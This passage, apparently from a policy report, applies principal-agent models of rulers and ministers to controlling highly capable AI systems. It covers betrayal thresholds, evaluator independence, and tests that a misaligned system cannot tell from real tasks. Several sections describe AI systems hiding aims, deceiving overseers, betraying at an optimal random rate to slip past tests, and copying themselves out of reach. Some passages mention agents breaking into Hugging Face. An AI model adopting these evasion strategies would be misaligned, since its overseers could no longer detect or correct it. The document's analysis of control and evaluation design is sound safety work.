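In the political models, rulers know less than their advisers about harvests and plots, but they know what an adviser could do to them, and they can choose someone else. These models were not built for a principal who understands only a small part of what her agent can do. We can still raise the agent's ability far beyond the usual range and see what each model implies, but the results are extrapolations. Most of them also assume that an AI system has something to gain from betrayal, and nobody knows whether it does.

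### Extending the political models

In our earlier example of Gehlbach, Luo and Pantoja's model, ability ran from 1 to 10, and a ruler had to pay her agent as much as a coup would be worth to him. Suppose a ruler whose ability is 8 can now hire agents whose ability is far above 10.

| Agent's ability | Value of his work | Price of his loyalty | Ruler's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60 | 45 | 15 |
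| 10 | 100 | 89 | 11 |
| 20 | 200 | 214 | −14 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,315 | −315 |

The principal does best with an agent who scores about 5.5, and she should refuse anyone above 15. An agent who scores 100 produces ten times as much as one who scores 10, but his loyalty costs almost fifteen times as much. She could afford him only if she scored at least 42 herself. A principal whose own ability is fixed should therefore hire someone much less able than the best agent available, and a very weak principal should rule alone.

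If the throne were worth 104 to every agent, instead of more to more capable ones, the agent who scores 100 would cost the ruler only 96, and the ruler would gladly employ him. We don't know whether control over people and resources would be worth more to a more capable AI system.

Loyalty also becomes more expensive as betrayal becomes harder to detect. If an agent can gain 10 by cheating and the ruler would catch him 5% of the time, she has to pay him 190 to keep him honest. If she would catch him 1% of the time, the wage is 990, and at 0.1% it is 9,990. Long before the wage got that high, she would do better to put up with the cheating or, if betrayal could ruin her, to do without the agent.

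Rewarding an agent for its loyalty may itself be dangerous. Paine's *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing* studies dictators who share power with an opposition. A share of power helps the opposition defend what the dictator has promised it, but the opposition can also use that power to attack her. If people gave an AI system computing power in return for its loyalty, it could use the computing power against them.

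McMahon and Slantchev reach the opposite conclusion, that a ruler should hire the ablest general and limit his resources. In their model, the army's strength is the general's competence multiplied by those resources, so the ruler has to control the resources more precisely when the general is more competent. Suppose she can control them only to the nearest 0.01. If the general's competence is 16, an error of that size adds only 0.16 to the army's strength. If his competence is 16,000, the same error adds 160, and a coup against guards of strength 1 would succeed 99% of the time.

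In other models the danger stops growing or even shrinks. Once Egorov and Sonin's vizier knows for certain when the dictator will fall, he takes any bribe above his wage, and further ability can't lower the bribe he will accept. Huber and McCarty's officials become easier to control as they make fewer mistakes. In our example of their model, a perfectly reliable official who expected a penalty of 40 lowered the tax he aimed for from 10 to 3.7. But if greater ability also helped him hide what he did, so that the expected penalty fell to 4, he would aim for 8, and the ruler's loss would rise from 14 to 64.

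| Model | Extrapolated prediction for a very able AI system | What the principal must still be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Gehlbach, Luo and Pantoja | She uses a weaker system or none | Refuse the ablest system |
| Egorov and Sonin | The danger levels off, and she may still prefer a weaker system | Choose how able it is |
| Becker and Stigler | She can no longer afford to buy its loyalty | Catch it sometimes and take away its reward |
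| McMahon and Slantchev | She uses the ablest system and limits its resources | Control its resources very exactly |
| Huber and McCarty | She uses the ablest system because it is the easiest to control | Notice what it does and punish it |
| Shih and colleagues | She relies on it in severe crises | Remove it before it becomes too strong |
| Zakharov | It does little to save her from a rival who would keep it running | Nothing |

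These predictions conflict partly because they make different assumptions about which powers the principal keeps. Most of the models combine a claim about how agents of a given ability behave with a claim about which agent a ruler picks. The well-known result that rulers surround themselves with mediocre loyalists is a claim of the second kind, and it requires a ruler who can reject the ablest candidate. If she can't, the claims about behaviour still hold, and the models predict more betrayal instead of worse service.

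### When rivalry takes away the choice

A company might want to use a weaker AI system because it is safer, but fear that a rival will use a stronger one. Suppose two companies share a market worth 20. If their systems are equally capable, each gets 10. If only one uses the most capable system available, it gets 16 and the other gets 4. Each company that uses the most capable system also creates a risk of disaster, which means an expected loss of 3 for each of the two companies. The table shows each company's share of the market minus its expected losses.

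| | Rival holds back | Rival uses the most capable system |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 10 | 1 |
| Company uses the most capable system | 13 | 4 |

Whatever its rival does, each company is better off by 3 if it uses the most capable system, so both do and get 4 each, though they could have had 10. In Glazer's model, employers also hire abler staff when outside competition is stiffer. In Dessein and Garicano's model of election campaigns, however, more competitors make loyalists more attractive, because able followers can leave for something better, which a company's AI system cannot do.

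In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude systems, published a policy that tied each level of AI capability to a set of safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Firstpost reports that Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

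The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* calls this a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Some of its commitments apply only when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

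The case fits the game in one respect, since Anthropic gave up a promise of restraint partly because its rivals had not made the same promise. But in the game, one company's restraint still halves the risk of disaster, even though it is bad for that company, whereas Anthropic argues that restraint by one careful developer could make the world less safe. That may be true if the developer's research and example make other companies' systems safer, but we cannot learn from the game whether they do, and Anthropic benefits from the conclusion. According to the policy, the situation it describes has not yet arisen.

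Competition was only one reason for the change. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its tests often could not settle whether a system had crossed a threshold. For example, its systems passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not use those tests to show that the risk was low, but passing them was not enough to show that the risk was high. It also thought that no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone. A principal who can't tell how dangerous her agent is will find it hard to persuade her rivals to hold back, even if they would like to.

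The original pledge may also have been weaker than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Such a pledge is like a promise in a dictatorship, which lasts only as long as the person who made it wants to keep it.

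A principal can also lose control over decisions she still formally makes. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers approve every decision.

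Suppose a ruler has to choose one of 100 sites for a fortress, and the system that draws up her shortlist has its own reasons to favour ten of them. It shows her the three of those ten that she will like best. She chooses freely from the three and gets, on average, roughly the ninth-best site of the hundred. That loss is modest for a fortress, but it would be serious if she were deciding whether to keep using the system and the shortlist left out switching it off.

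### How much risk of betrayal is worth taking?

A principal who still has a choice needs to know how likely betrayal has to be before she should refuse the agent. Let B be her benefit from a loyal agent, D the damage if he betrays her, and p the chance that he does. Compared with having no agent, she can expect (1−p)B − pD. This is positive as long as

p < B/(B + D).

| Benefit B | Damage D | Highest chance of betrayal worth accepting |
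|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.1% |

She can accept up to a 50% chance of betrayal when the benefit and the damage are equal, but only about a 1% chance when the damage is a hundred times the benefit. If betrayal is permanent, as when the agent takes over and nobody can remove him, the damage includes all the benefits she would have enjoyed in later years.

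The third and fourth rows show what follows if Hanson is right that a principal's gains and losses grow in proportion. An agent ten times as able brings ten times the benefit and could do ten times the damage, so the principal can accept the same 1%. If the damage grows faster than the benefit, as in the last row, a more able agent has to be more trustworthy to be worth hiring.

The alternative to a strong system is often a weaker one rather than none. If the weaker system would bring a benefit of B₀ with no risk, the strong system is worth using only if its chance of betrayal is below (B − B₀)/(B + D). With B at 10, D at 1,000 and B₀ at 8, the limit falls from 1% to 0.2%, because the strong system adds only 2 to the benefit but carries all of the risk. This is the simplest argument for choosing a less capable system than the best available, and it does not assume that more capable agents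 are less loyal.

Showing that a system's chance of betrayal is as low as 1% takes a lot of evidence. Suppose a developer tempts a system 300 times and it never gives in. A system with a 1% betrayal rate would have only about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests, so the developer has fairly good evidence that the true rate is lower. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a betrayal. Developers can easily run that many, but the tests are informative only if the system behaves in them as it would if the temptation were real.

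### What to tell an AI system that may be hostile

Fudenberg and Liang study a principal who does not know whether an AI system fully shares her goals or fully opposes them. Both kinds of system know the truth, so the gap in knowledge between the system and the principal is already very large in this model. She makes the final decision, but she can control the system only by choosing what information it may use.

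In the main example, a doctor knows that a risky treatment would work for 40% of her patients and fail for the other 60%. She gains 1 for each patient she treats correctly, loses 1 for each she treats wrongly, and gets 0 for each she leaves alone. If she treated everyone, she would average 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 per patient, so without AI she treats nobody and gets 0.

Now she lets an AI system see one more fact about each patient, which divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. She doesn't know how this fact relates to the treatment, so the system tells her. She can check its report only against her knowledge that 40% of all patients need treating.

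At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need the treatment. An aligned system reports this, she treats that group, and she gets 0.4. A misaligned system reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the lie passes her check. She treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and gets −0.6.

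Fudenberg and Liang call this arrangement the trust point. She gives the worst case a weight of α, which we can read as the chance that the system is misaligned. Trust is then worth 0.4(1−α) − 0.6α, or 0.4 − α, so it beats having no AI as long as α is below 40%. The break-even formula gives the same answer, with B at 0.4 and D at 0.6.

Giving the system no information at all is the distrust point, which is always worth 0. A hedge point lies between the two, where the doctor gives the system a fact that singles out just under 20% of the patients. An aligned system can then find nearly 20% who need treatment, for a gain of 0.2, and a misaligned one can get her to treat nearly 20% who don't, for a loss of 0.2. The misaligned system can't persuade her to treat everyone else, because she treats a group only if she believes that at least half of it needs treatment. The remaining group contains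 slightly more than 80% of the patients, so half of it would be more than the 40% she knows need treatment in total.

| Weight on the worst case α | Trust | Hedge | Distrust | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0 | Trust |
| 35% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0 | Hedge |
| 45% | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0 | Hedge |
| 60% | −0.20 | −0.04 | 0 | Distrust |

Trusting the system is better than telling it nothing up to 40%, but it is the best choice only up to one third. Hedging is best between one third and one half, and above one half she should tell the system nothing. Hedging is worthwhile because it cuts the possible damage by two thirds while only halving the possible benefit, from 0.4 to 0.2.

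The doctor can check the system's report against what she already knows, which limits the damage a lie can do. She is easier to deceive when she knows less. If only 25% of patients needed the treatment, no lie could persuade her to treat a majority of them. The best and worst cases would then be 0.25 and −0.25, equally far from zero, and she could trust the system fully whenever the weight on the worst case was less than one half.

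The model also implies, uncomfortably, that an overseer goes on trusting the AI longest where its own data give it the least guidance. Fudenberg and Liang describe a hospital with two groups of patients, one in which 65% need treatment and one in which 52% do. As the hospital grows more suspicious of the AI, it hedges first in the 65% group. By our calculation from their formula, it should start there when it gives the worst case a weight of 12.5%, but in the 52% group only at about 48%. This is because hedging lowers the best result only from 0.65 to 0.60 in the first group, but from 0.52 to 0.08 in the second.

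A principal can do better if she also knows how informative a fact could be. Suppose 30% of patients need treatment and the worst case weighs 50%, so that ordinary facts would gain the doctor nothing on average. She looks for a fact that can prove a patient needs the treatment but can never prove that he doesn't. With the best such fact, an aligned system identifies 16% of patients, all of whom need treatment. A misaligned system can still direct her to the wrong 16%, but some of those will need treatment too. Her result is 0.16 at best and −0.11 at worst, which is slightly better than nothing on average. With facts like this, she should keep using the system until the worst case weighs 71%. But she has to learn the fact's limits from a source other than the system.

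Fudenberg and Liang point out that their model leaves out partly aligned systems and repeated decisions. A hostile system in a long relationship might give good advice for years to earn the doctor's trust. The system in the model also only gives advice, so it can do no more harm than the doctor could with the treatments available to her. A system that can act for itself may have no such limit.

### Delegating every decision, or only some

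Herrmann and colleagues' finding that delegating every decision requires near-perfect alignment builds on a 2021 theorem by Kevin Dorst and colleagues. If the principal and the agent want the same things and face the same decisions, the principal prefers the agent's choice in every possible decision if and only if she totally trusts his beliefs. Total trust means that for any quantity X and threshold t, if she learned that he expects X to be at least t, she would expect it to be at least t too.

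Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with two states of the world, a and b, which the principal thinks equally likely. The agent gives the true state a probability of 80% when it is a and 90% when it is b. A bet on the right state wins 1, and a bet on the wrong state loses 1. If the principal places the bet herself, her expected payoff is 0. If she lets the agent place it, she always gets 1, because he always names the right state even though he is never certain of it.

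Their own theorem allows the agent's values to differ from the principal's. She prefers his choice in every decision if and only if, whenever knowing what he believes and wants would lead her to prefer one act to another, he prefers it too. It follows that if he thinks one event more likely than another, she would have to consider it at least as likely.

This is because a single disagreement is enough to make a ruler regret part of a universal delegation. Suppose she would rather build a bridge than a temple, even knowing everything about the agent's outlook, while the agent would rather build the temple. If a decision came up in which nothing else was at stake, she would regret having given it to him, but her promise to hand over every decision includes that one.

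The theorem is less alarming than it may sound, because "every decision" includes any contrived one a mathematician can construct, and no government or company faces all of those. When the range of decisions is narrower, the principal can tolerate disagreement. Herrmann and colleagues imagine a principal who must take or refuse a bet on rain. Her adviser always puts the chance of rain at 60% or 40%, but she believes he is too cautious: his 60% means certain rain and his 40% means none. If the bet costs 0.9 and pays 1, he will refuse it even when his forecast of 60% would make her want to take it. She should still let him decide, whatever the bet costs, because his choice is never worse than the one she would have made alone and is sometimes better.

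The agent's reach, meaning the acts open to him, can matter more than his values. In another of their examples, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and aims. Alice has access to three boxes that may contain gains or losses, and Bob has access to those and two more that hold only gains. Herrmann and colleagues score each person by average losses minus average gains, counting a missed gain as a loss, so a lower score is better. Alice scores −0.11 and Bob −1.57, so she should delegate to him.

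By our calculation, Alice's winnings average 0.67 a box and Bob's 1.90, so he could keep up to 1.23 a box and she would still gain from using him. Measured by the score, his fee could be slightly higher, up to 1.46, because the score also counts her missed gains against her. Herrmann and colleagues add that even an agent trying to harm the principal could be worth using, if the worst he could do were better for her than the best she could do alone.

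Greater reach can also harm Alice. Suppose Bob gains access to a sixth box, which benefits him but has a payoff of −20 for Alice. If he opens it, her average payoff over his six boxes falls to −1.75, and she would be better off without him. Bob's values need not have changed, since he may always have wanted what was in that box but been unable to open it.

This example suggests why a large capability gap would be hard to manage even if a system's aims stayed the same. To judge whether delegation is worthwhile, a principal has to estimate what decisions the agent will face and what he could do in each. A ruler can list most of the things a minister might do, but people might not be able to list what a far more capable system could do, in which case they could not work out B or D. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could learn from experience by sometimes delegating and sometimes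 deciding herself, but they accept that this becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

### Do the checks fail together?

Societies usually rely on more than one safeguard. A central bank, for example, publishes its reasoning, its governor answers questions in parliament, and politicians can replace the governor. If the bank explains its reasoning badly, the other two checks still work. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that a large enough capability gap between an agent and its overseers would weaken all such checks at once, because each depends on the overseers being able to judge the agent's work for themselves.

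Suppose a government has three independent checks on an AI system. Each catches a betrayal 80% of the time if the overseers understand what the system is doing, and never if they don't. If the overseers understand 95% of what it does, the three checks together catch about 94% of betrayals. If they understand 10%, the checks catch just under 10%, and adding a hundred more of the same kind would not raise that above 10%.

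Rost imagines a single AI system with a limited role in government, such as verifying treaties. It is far more capable than any human institution, but it tries to carry out its mandate. People can suspend or dissolve it, and they must renew its authority regularly. He assesses this arrangement on legitimacy, accountability, openness to correction, freedom from domination, limits on scope, and resilience, and finds structural failures in four of the six. He thinks better institutions might fix two of these by keeping the system within its scope and preventing it from becoming a single point of failure. The other two would need new political theory. Citizens could not follow the reasons for the system's decisions, and they would live under a power able to interfere with them at will, even if it never did.

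His account of scope describes another way a principal can lose her freedom to choose. A legislature sees the system perform well, so it keeps giving it more tasks. In a crisis the system oversteps its mandate, the result is good, and politicians approve the action afterwards. Each step may seem sensible at the time, but the legislature can end up depending on the system without ever deciding to.

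This is one author's framework, and it rests on argument and institutional examples, not measurements. Rost directs an organisation that studies how to govern AI systems far more capable than people, which he declares as a competing interest. He raises the objection that his conclusion is built into his criteria, since he takes them from democratic theories that assume citizens can understand their rulers. He replies that the same criteria give varied results for existing institutions. That shows the criteria can be used to distinguish between human institutions, but not that they are the right ones for judging anything other than human institutions.

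Rost's definition of a radical gap is also somewhat circular. He defines it as a gap large enough to break the mechanisms that work under smaller gaps, so oversight fails under a radical gap by definition. His substantive claim is that the checks fail together, which seems most plausible for checks that require overseers to follow the system's reasoning. Other checks need much less understanding. A parliament can dismiss a central banker because inflation has reached 15%, even if it doesn't understand his models. Rost accepts that sanctions are the easiest part of accountability to preserve, though they work only if the system cannot evade them.

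His conclusion also depends on why people cannot follow the system's reasoning. Better tools could restore several checks at once if people merely lack the tools to read it, but not if no human could follow it even with perfect tools. Rost expects the second, because he thinks a system confined to reasoning people can follow would lose its advantage. But people can often check an answer that they could never have found, such as the solution to a hard puzzle, so the system would not always lose its advantage.

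### Does superior competence qualify an AI system to govern?

Some political thinkers have argued that those who know best should rule. The political scientist Robert Dahl, who criticised this view, called it guardianship (which is distinct from the guardianship dilemma about armies). As Rost summarises him, Dahl argued that no group of people could have the knowledge and virtue that guardians would need. A superintelligent system might have the knowledge, but Dahl's objection about virtue would still apply.

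The models of delegation make that remaining half more important. In the break-even formula, a more competent ruler raises B but may also raise D, and people have to be confident that p is small. Competence is no evidence that p is small, and it can make p harder to estimate if an abler system is better at hiding what it does. So even someone who cares only about results cannot conclude "this system should govern" from "this system would govern best if it were loyal" alone.

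David Estlund has a different objection, which would apply even to a perfectly loyal system. He uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of inferring from someone's greater knowledge that he has the right to give orders. A doctor may know what a patient should eat, but that does not entitle her to make him eat it.

The best reply is that people already accept authorities whose reasoning they don't fully understand, and are often right to. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people do what they already have good reason to do. On this view, citizens can judge an authority by its track record alone, without understanding the reasoning behind each decision. If an AI system had kept prices stable and prevented epidemics for decades, a defender of its rule could fairly ask what people would gain by going back to less able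 rulers whose decisions most citizens don't understand either.

Rost considers this the strongest case for AI in government, but he doubts that people could judge the system's record independently. The system might influence the measures they used to judge it, and it might be the only one able to tell whether those measures still tracked what people cared about. His doubt applies less to results that people can see for themselves, such as whether they have enough to eat.

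A track record is better evidence of competence than of loyalty. It is a good guide when failures are frequent, visible and small, because people can stop using the system before it does much harm, but a poor guide to the risk of a rare and enormous betrayal. If a betrayal would do a hundred times as much damage as the system does good in a year, people should accept no more than about a 1% chance of betrayal each year. A system with that chance would still have a 37% probability of going a century without betraying anyone. A system that was waiting until it could betray people safely, like the ablest vizier in Egorov and Sonin's model, would also have a clean record until it acted.

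## What has weakened the trade-off, and would it work for AI?

A ruler can employ able people more safely if she reduces what they could gain from betrayal, increases what they could lose by it, or finds people who don't want to betray her. Rulers have tried all three for thousands of years, with mixed results.

### Servants who could not take the throne

A coup is worth less to someone whom nobody would accept as ruler. In our example of Gehlbach, Luo and Pantoja's model, a ruler with an ability of 8 had to pay 89 to keep an agent with an ability of 10 loyal, and gained 11. If the throne were worth only a quarter as much to him, his loyalty would cost 22 and she would gain 78. She would also gain 671 from the agent with an ability of 100, whose loyalty had cost more than he produced.

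Eunuchs could not found a dynasty, and Byzantine custom barred them from the throne. The emperor Justinian recalled his general Belisarius from Italy in 540, after the Goths offered Belisarius a crown. Justinian later gave the command and a larger army to Narses, a eunuch, who completed the conquest.

But a eunuch could hold power without being emperor. In ninth-century China, eunuchs commanded the palace armies and chose most of the emperors. When the emperor Wenzong plotted to kill them in 835, they found out and killed his chief ministers and more than a thousand other people. Foreign guards were no safer. The Turkish soldiers who guarded the caliphs in Iraq could not become caliph, but they murdered one in 861 and installed and removed his successors for the next decade. In Egypt, the enslaved soldiers known as Mamluks took the throne in 1250.

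A law that stopped AI systems from owning property or holding office would resemble the custom about eunuchs. It would deny them the formal title, but a system that prepared every decision could still control the person who signed. A developer can go further by wiping the system's memory after each task, letting its passwords expire and giving it computing power only for the current task. If the system can keep nothing between tasks, it cannot build a fortune from small yearly rents.

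This remedy doesn't depend on the system's goals, which makes it more promising for AI than most of the others. But it limits the system's usefulness, since an agent that forgets everything each evening can't manage a long project. It also fails if the system can find resources elsewhere, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

### Hostages, relatives and shared guilt

A hostage gives a subordinate more to lose if a betrayal fails. From the 1630s, Japan's shoguns made the regional lords keep their wives and heirs in Edo, the shogun's capital. No lord overthrew the government for more than two centuries. The shogunate relaxed the rules in 1862 and fell less than six years later, though it relaxed them partly because it was already weak.

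In our earlier example of deterrence, a minister who could gain 10 by cheating, with a 5% chance of getting caught, needed a wage of 190 to stay honest. If he would also lose a hostage worth H to him when caught, the wage falls to 190 − H, so a hostage he values at 150 lowers it to 40. The threat is much weaker against someone who expects to win a rebellion, because he could then free the hostage.

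Relatives have a different reason to be loyal, since they may lose everything if the family falls. But unlike eunuchs, they can take the throne themselves. Qaboos of Oman overthrew his father in 1970, and Hamad of Qatar did the same in 1995.

Shared guilt can keep an agent loyal by ruining his prospects under the next government. In October 1943 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, spoke openly to senior Nazis about the murder of the Jews, and some historians think he wanted to make them feel like accomplices with no way out. Yet in April 1945 Himmler tried to negotiate with the Western Allies behind Hitler's back. Although few people were less likely to be pardoned, he seems to have thought he had a chance.

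An AI system has no family to hold hostage, and nobody knows whether it minds being deleted or retrained. If it has a long-term aim, it has an indirect reason to mind, because it can't pursue the aim once its developer has switched it off or trained the aim away. A developer might make the threat stronger by training the system to value its own survival, but that would also give the system a reason to copy itself to a place the developer couldn't reach. A Japanese lord who fled had to leave his family behind in Edo, whereas an AI system that escaped would also put what the developer was threatening, its own survival, out of the developer's reach.

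### Promises from a constrained ruler

A ruler who answers to courts and a parliament can keep a promise of mild punishment. Egorov and Sonin argue that this helps her attract able ministers. Henry VIII executed his chief minister, Thomas Cromwell, in 1540, whereas Robert Walpole retired with an earldom after losing control of the House of Commons in 1742.

AI systems don't apply for their posts, so mercy can't improve the field of candidates. But a promise could still change how a system behaves once it has something to hide. Suppose a system has an aim its developer would not approve of. Pursuing the aim is worth 100 to the system, and it has a 20% chance of hiding the aim long enough to do so, which makes concealment worth 20. The developer offers it something worth 40 if it confesses. If the system thinks the developer is 60% likely to keep its word, confession is worth 24 and the system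 should confess. At 40%, confession is worth only 16 and the system should keep hiding its aim.

A minister can see what happened to his predecessors and consult a lawyer, whereas an AI system sees mostly what its developer shows it, and no court would hear its complaint. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the parameters of its publicly released models (the numbers that make up a trained model) for at least as long as the company exists. The promise is concrete and outsiders could check it, but Anthropic could revise it, as it revised its commitment to pause development.

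Developers also tell AI systems many things that aren't true, because testing loyalty usually requires a false story. A system that knows this has good reason to doubt any offer. A developer could reserve a phrase for real offers and never use it in tests, or let an independent body hold what it has promised. Either would make the promise more believable, but only to a system that could verify the arrangement.

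### Concessions that arm a partner

A ruler can give a powerful partner a permanent share of power instead of asking him to trust her, but he may then use that power against her. Paine (2024) models this danger in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing* and gives the example of Chad, where a 1979 agreement divided the presidency, the vice presidency and the defence ministry among three warring parties. The minister of defence then attacked the government with his own troops, and by 1982 he had won. Paine also notes that in Africa, ethnic groups with posts in the central government attempt coups, and succeed, more often than groups without them.

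Our simplified version of the model shows when a ruler will refuse to share power. Power is worth 100, and a revolt destroys 20. If she shares nothing, her partner revolts and has a 50% chance of winning, so each can expect 40. Sharing power may improve his chance of winning a later revolt, in which case she has to give him enough to make peace as attractive as revolt.

| Partner's chance of winning after the deal | What she must give him | What she keeps | What she does |
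|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 60 | Shares power |
| 60% | 48 | 52 | Shares power |
| 80% | 64 | 36 | Fights now and expects 40 |

With a chance of 80%, the two fight although both would prefer an equal split of power, with 50 each. That split would require the partner to promise not to use his new strength, and he can't make that promise credible. The problem in the models is usually the ruler's broken promises, but here it is the partner's.

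Paine presented a newer version, which includes two more obstacles, in January 2026 at a session hosted by the Society for Institutional and Organizational Economics. A partner who expects a good deal later may accept less now, and the delay risks a conflict. A ruler is also more willing to take back a concession when the partner would be more likely to win a revolt. Paine finds that some of this harm is smaller if the partner is strong in defence.

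That suggests giving an AI system things that protect it without helping it to attack. If an independent body stored a copy of the system, the developer could not destroy it completely, but the stored copy would have no way to act. Computing power would help the system do almost anything, including attack. Concessions can also be temporary, unlike the land that medieval kings gave their supporters when they were short of coin. That land became hereditary, and Paine writes that France's Capetian kings were weaker than their most powerful dukes for centuries. Public jobs and housing can win support without giving the recipients military power.

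Paine's earlier article *Strategic Power Sharing* gives another reason for caution. Paine found that a ruler can hasten her own overthrow by raising a challenger's strength from low to intermediate. If AI systems can't yet threaten anyone's hold on power, granting them lasting resources would move them from low strength toward intermediate.

### Professional ethics and training

All these measures are meant to keep agents from gaining by betrayal. A ruler would not need them if her agents had no wish to betray her, and many people do serve loyally because of their training and professional standards. Samuel Huntington argued in 1957 that professional soldiers stay out of politics. Samuel Finer objected in 1962 that they may come to see themselves as servants of the nation rather than of the government in power. Chile's army had a reputation for professionalism when it overthrew President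 Allende in 1973.

Finer's objection also applies to AI. Developers try to train systems that refuse to help with serious crimes even when a user orders them to, and such a system needs some standard other than obedience. If its idea of the public good were mistaken, the same training could lead it to act against the people it works for.

A developer that trains a system to be loyal still needs to know whether the training has worked. Rulers have long needed to know whether their ministers were loyal. The *Arthashastra*, an Indian treatise on government from about two thousand years ago, advises a king to test each minister by sending secret agents to invite him to join a fake plot, tempting him in turn with religion, money, love and fear.

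A disloyal minister who recognises the test will refuse just as firmly as a loyal one. Suppose one minister in five is disloyal and all the disloyal ones recognise every test. Then everyone passes, and one in five is still disloyal, however many tests the king runs.

### Tests that look like the real thing

The situation changes if the agent can't tell a test from the real task. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) study a principal who can neither punish an AI system nor limit what it can do, but who can test it on simulated tasks and keep it from knowing whether the present task is real. This would be hard to do with a minister, who would remember earlier fake plots and might have warned his friends about them, but a developer can start an AI system each time with no memory of earlier tests.

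Suppose a developer hides a disloyal system's one real task among a number of tests. The system can't remember earlier tasks, so its best strategy is to betray at random, with the same probability each time. If it betrays often, it will fail a test and never be given the real task, but if it betrays rarely, it will probably behave well when the task is real. The table shows the probability that gives it the best chance of success.

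| Tests | Best rate of betrayal | Chance that it passes every test and betrays in the real task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 9 | 10% | 3.9% |
| 99 | 1% | 0.4% |

Chen and colleagues find that with enough tests a principal can screen out misaligned systems, or make them behave in the real task, as reliably as she likes. The screening works even if she can't commit to a testing plan in advance, but then tests help only if the system can't remember.

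Our example has only one real task, but a company might use a system for millions. If there are as many real tasks as tests, the system's best chance of passing every test and then betraying at least once is 25%, no matter how many tests there are. If there are a thousand real tasks for every test, that chance rises to 99%. A developer who fears a single catastrophic betrayal therefore has to keep mixing tests with real work after release, so as to be able to withdraw the system if it fails one.

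Small differences between tests and reality matter too. Suppose some detail appears in 10% of real tasks but only 1% of tests. A system that betrays only when it sees the detail is ten times as likely to succeed against 99 tests, so the developer needs about a thousand tests to bring the chance of success back down to 0.4%. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that screening still works when the system has partial clues. But if the detail never appears in a test, the system can wait for it and pass every test, however many there are.

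*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) likewise concludes that effective evaluation depends on the system being unable to tell a simulation from real use and forgetting whether it has been in a simulation before. Both conditions are becoming harder to meet. Some AI systems keep notes between tasks, and they may learn about tests from published research. OpenAI's Astra already mentions in much of its reasoning that it may be in a test.

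Some temptations are also hard to fake. A developer can stage thousands of chances to steal a password, but would struggle to stage a convincing chance to take over a government. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, says it is very difficult to ensure that test results reveal much about other settings.

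### Evaluators inside the companies

A developer that wants to release a system has a reason to accept weak tests. Independent evaluators could correct this by making it more likely that someone notices a disloyal system or a careless company. Because these evaluators act as inspectors for the public, it matters who pays them. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and slightly more for providing it with other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts, and in 2002 the United States banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

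In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, both companies signed the voluntary White House accord, which also calls for an independent auditor or evaluator.

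Of the two, Anthropic has gone further. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction. Other evaluators have weaker rights. For example, SecureBio, which studies biological risks, still needs approval to publish.

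The loss of the veto matters because a veto can make a company look safer than it is. If evaluators write ten reviews and the company suppresses the two bad ones, the public sees eight good reviews and may not know that any are missing. METR's earlier work carried this risk. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though Anthropic redacted nothing.

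METR published two more reports on Anthropic in November. In one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This shows that METR was not simply repeating the company's view.

The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how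 to go faster. He acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The public therefore has to trust the judgement of METR, a second agent whose work it can't fully verify. McCandlish also said that this assessment began well before the September pledge and is separate from it.

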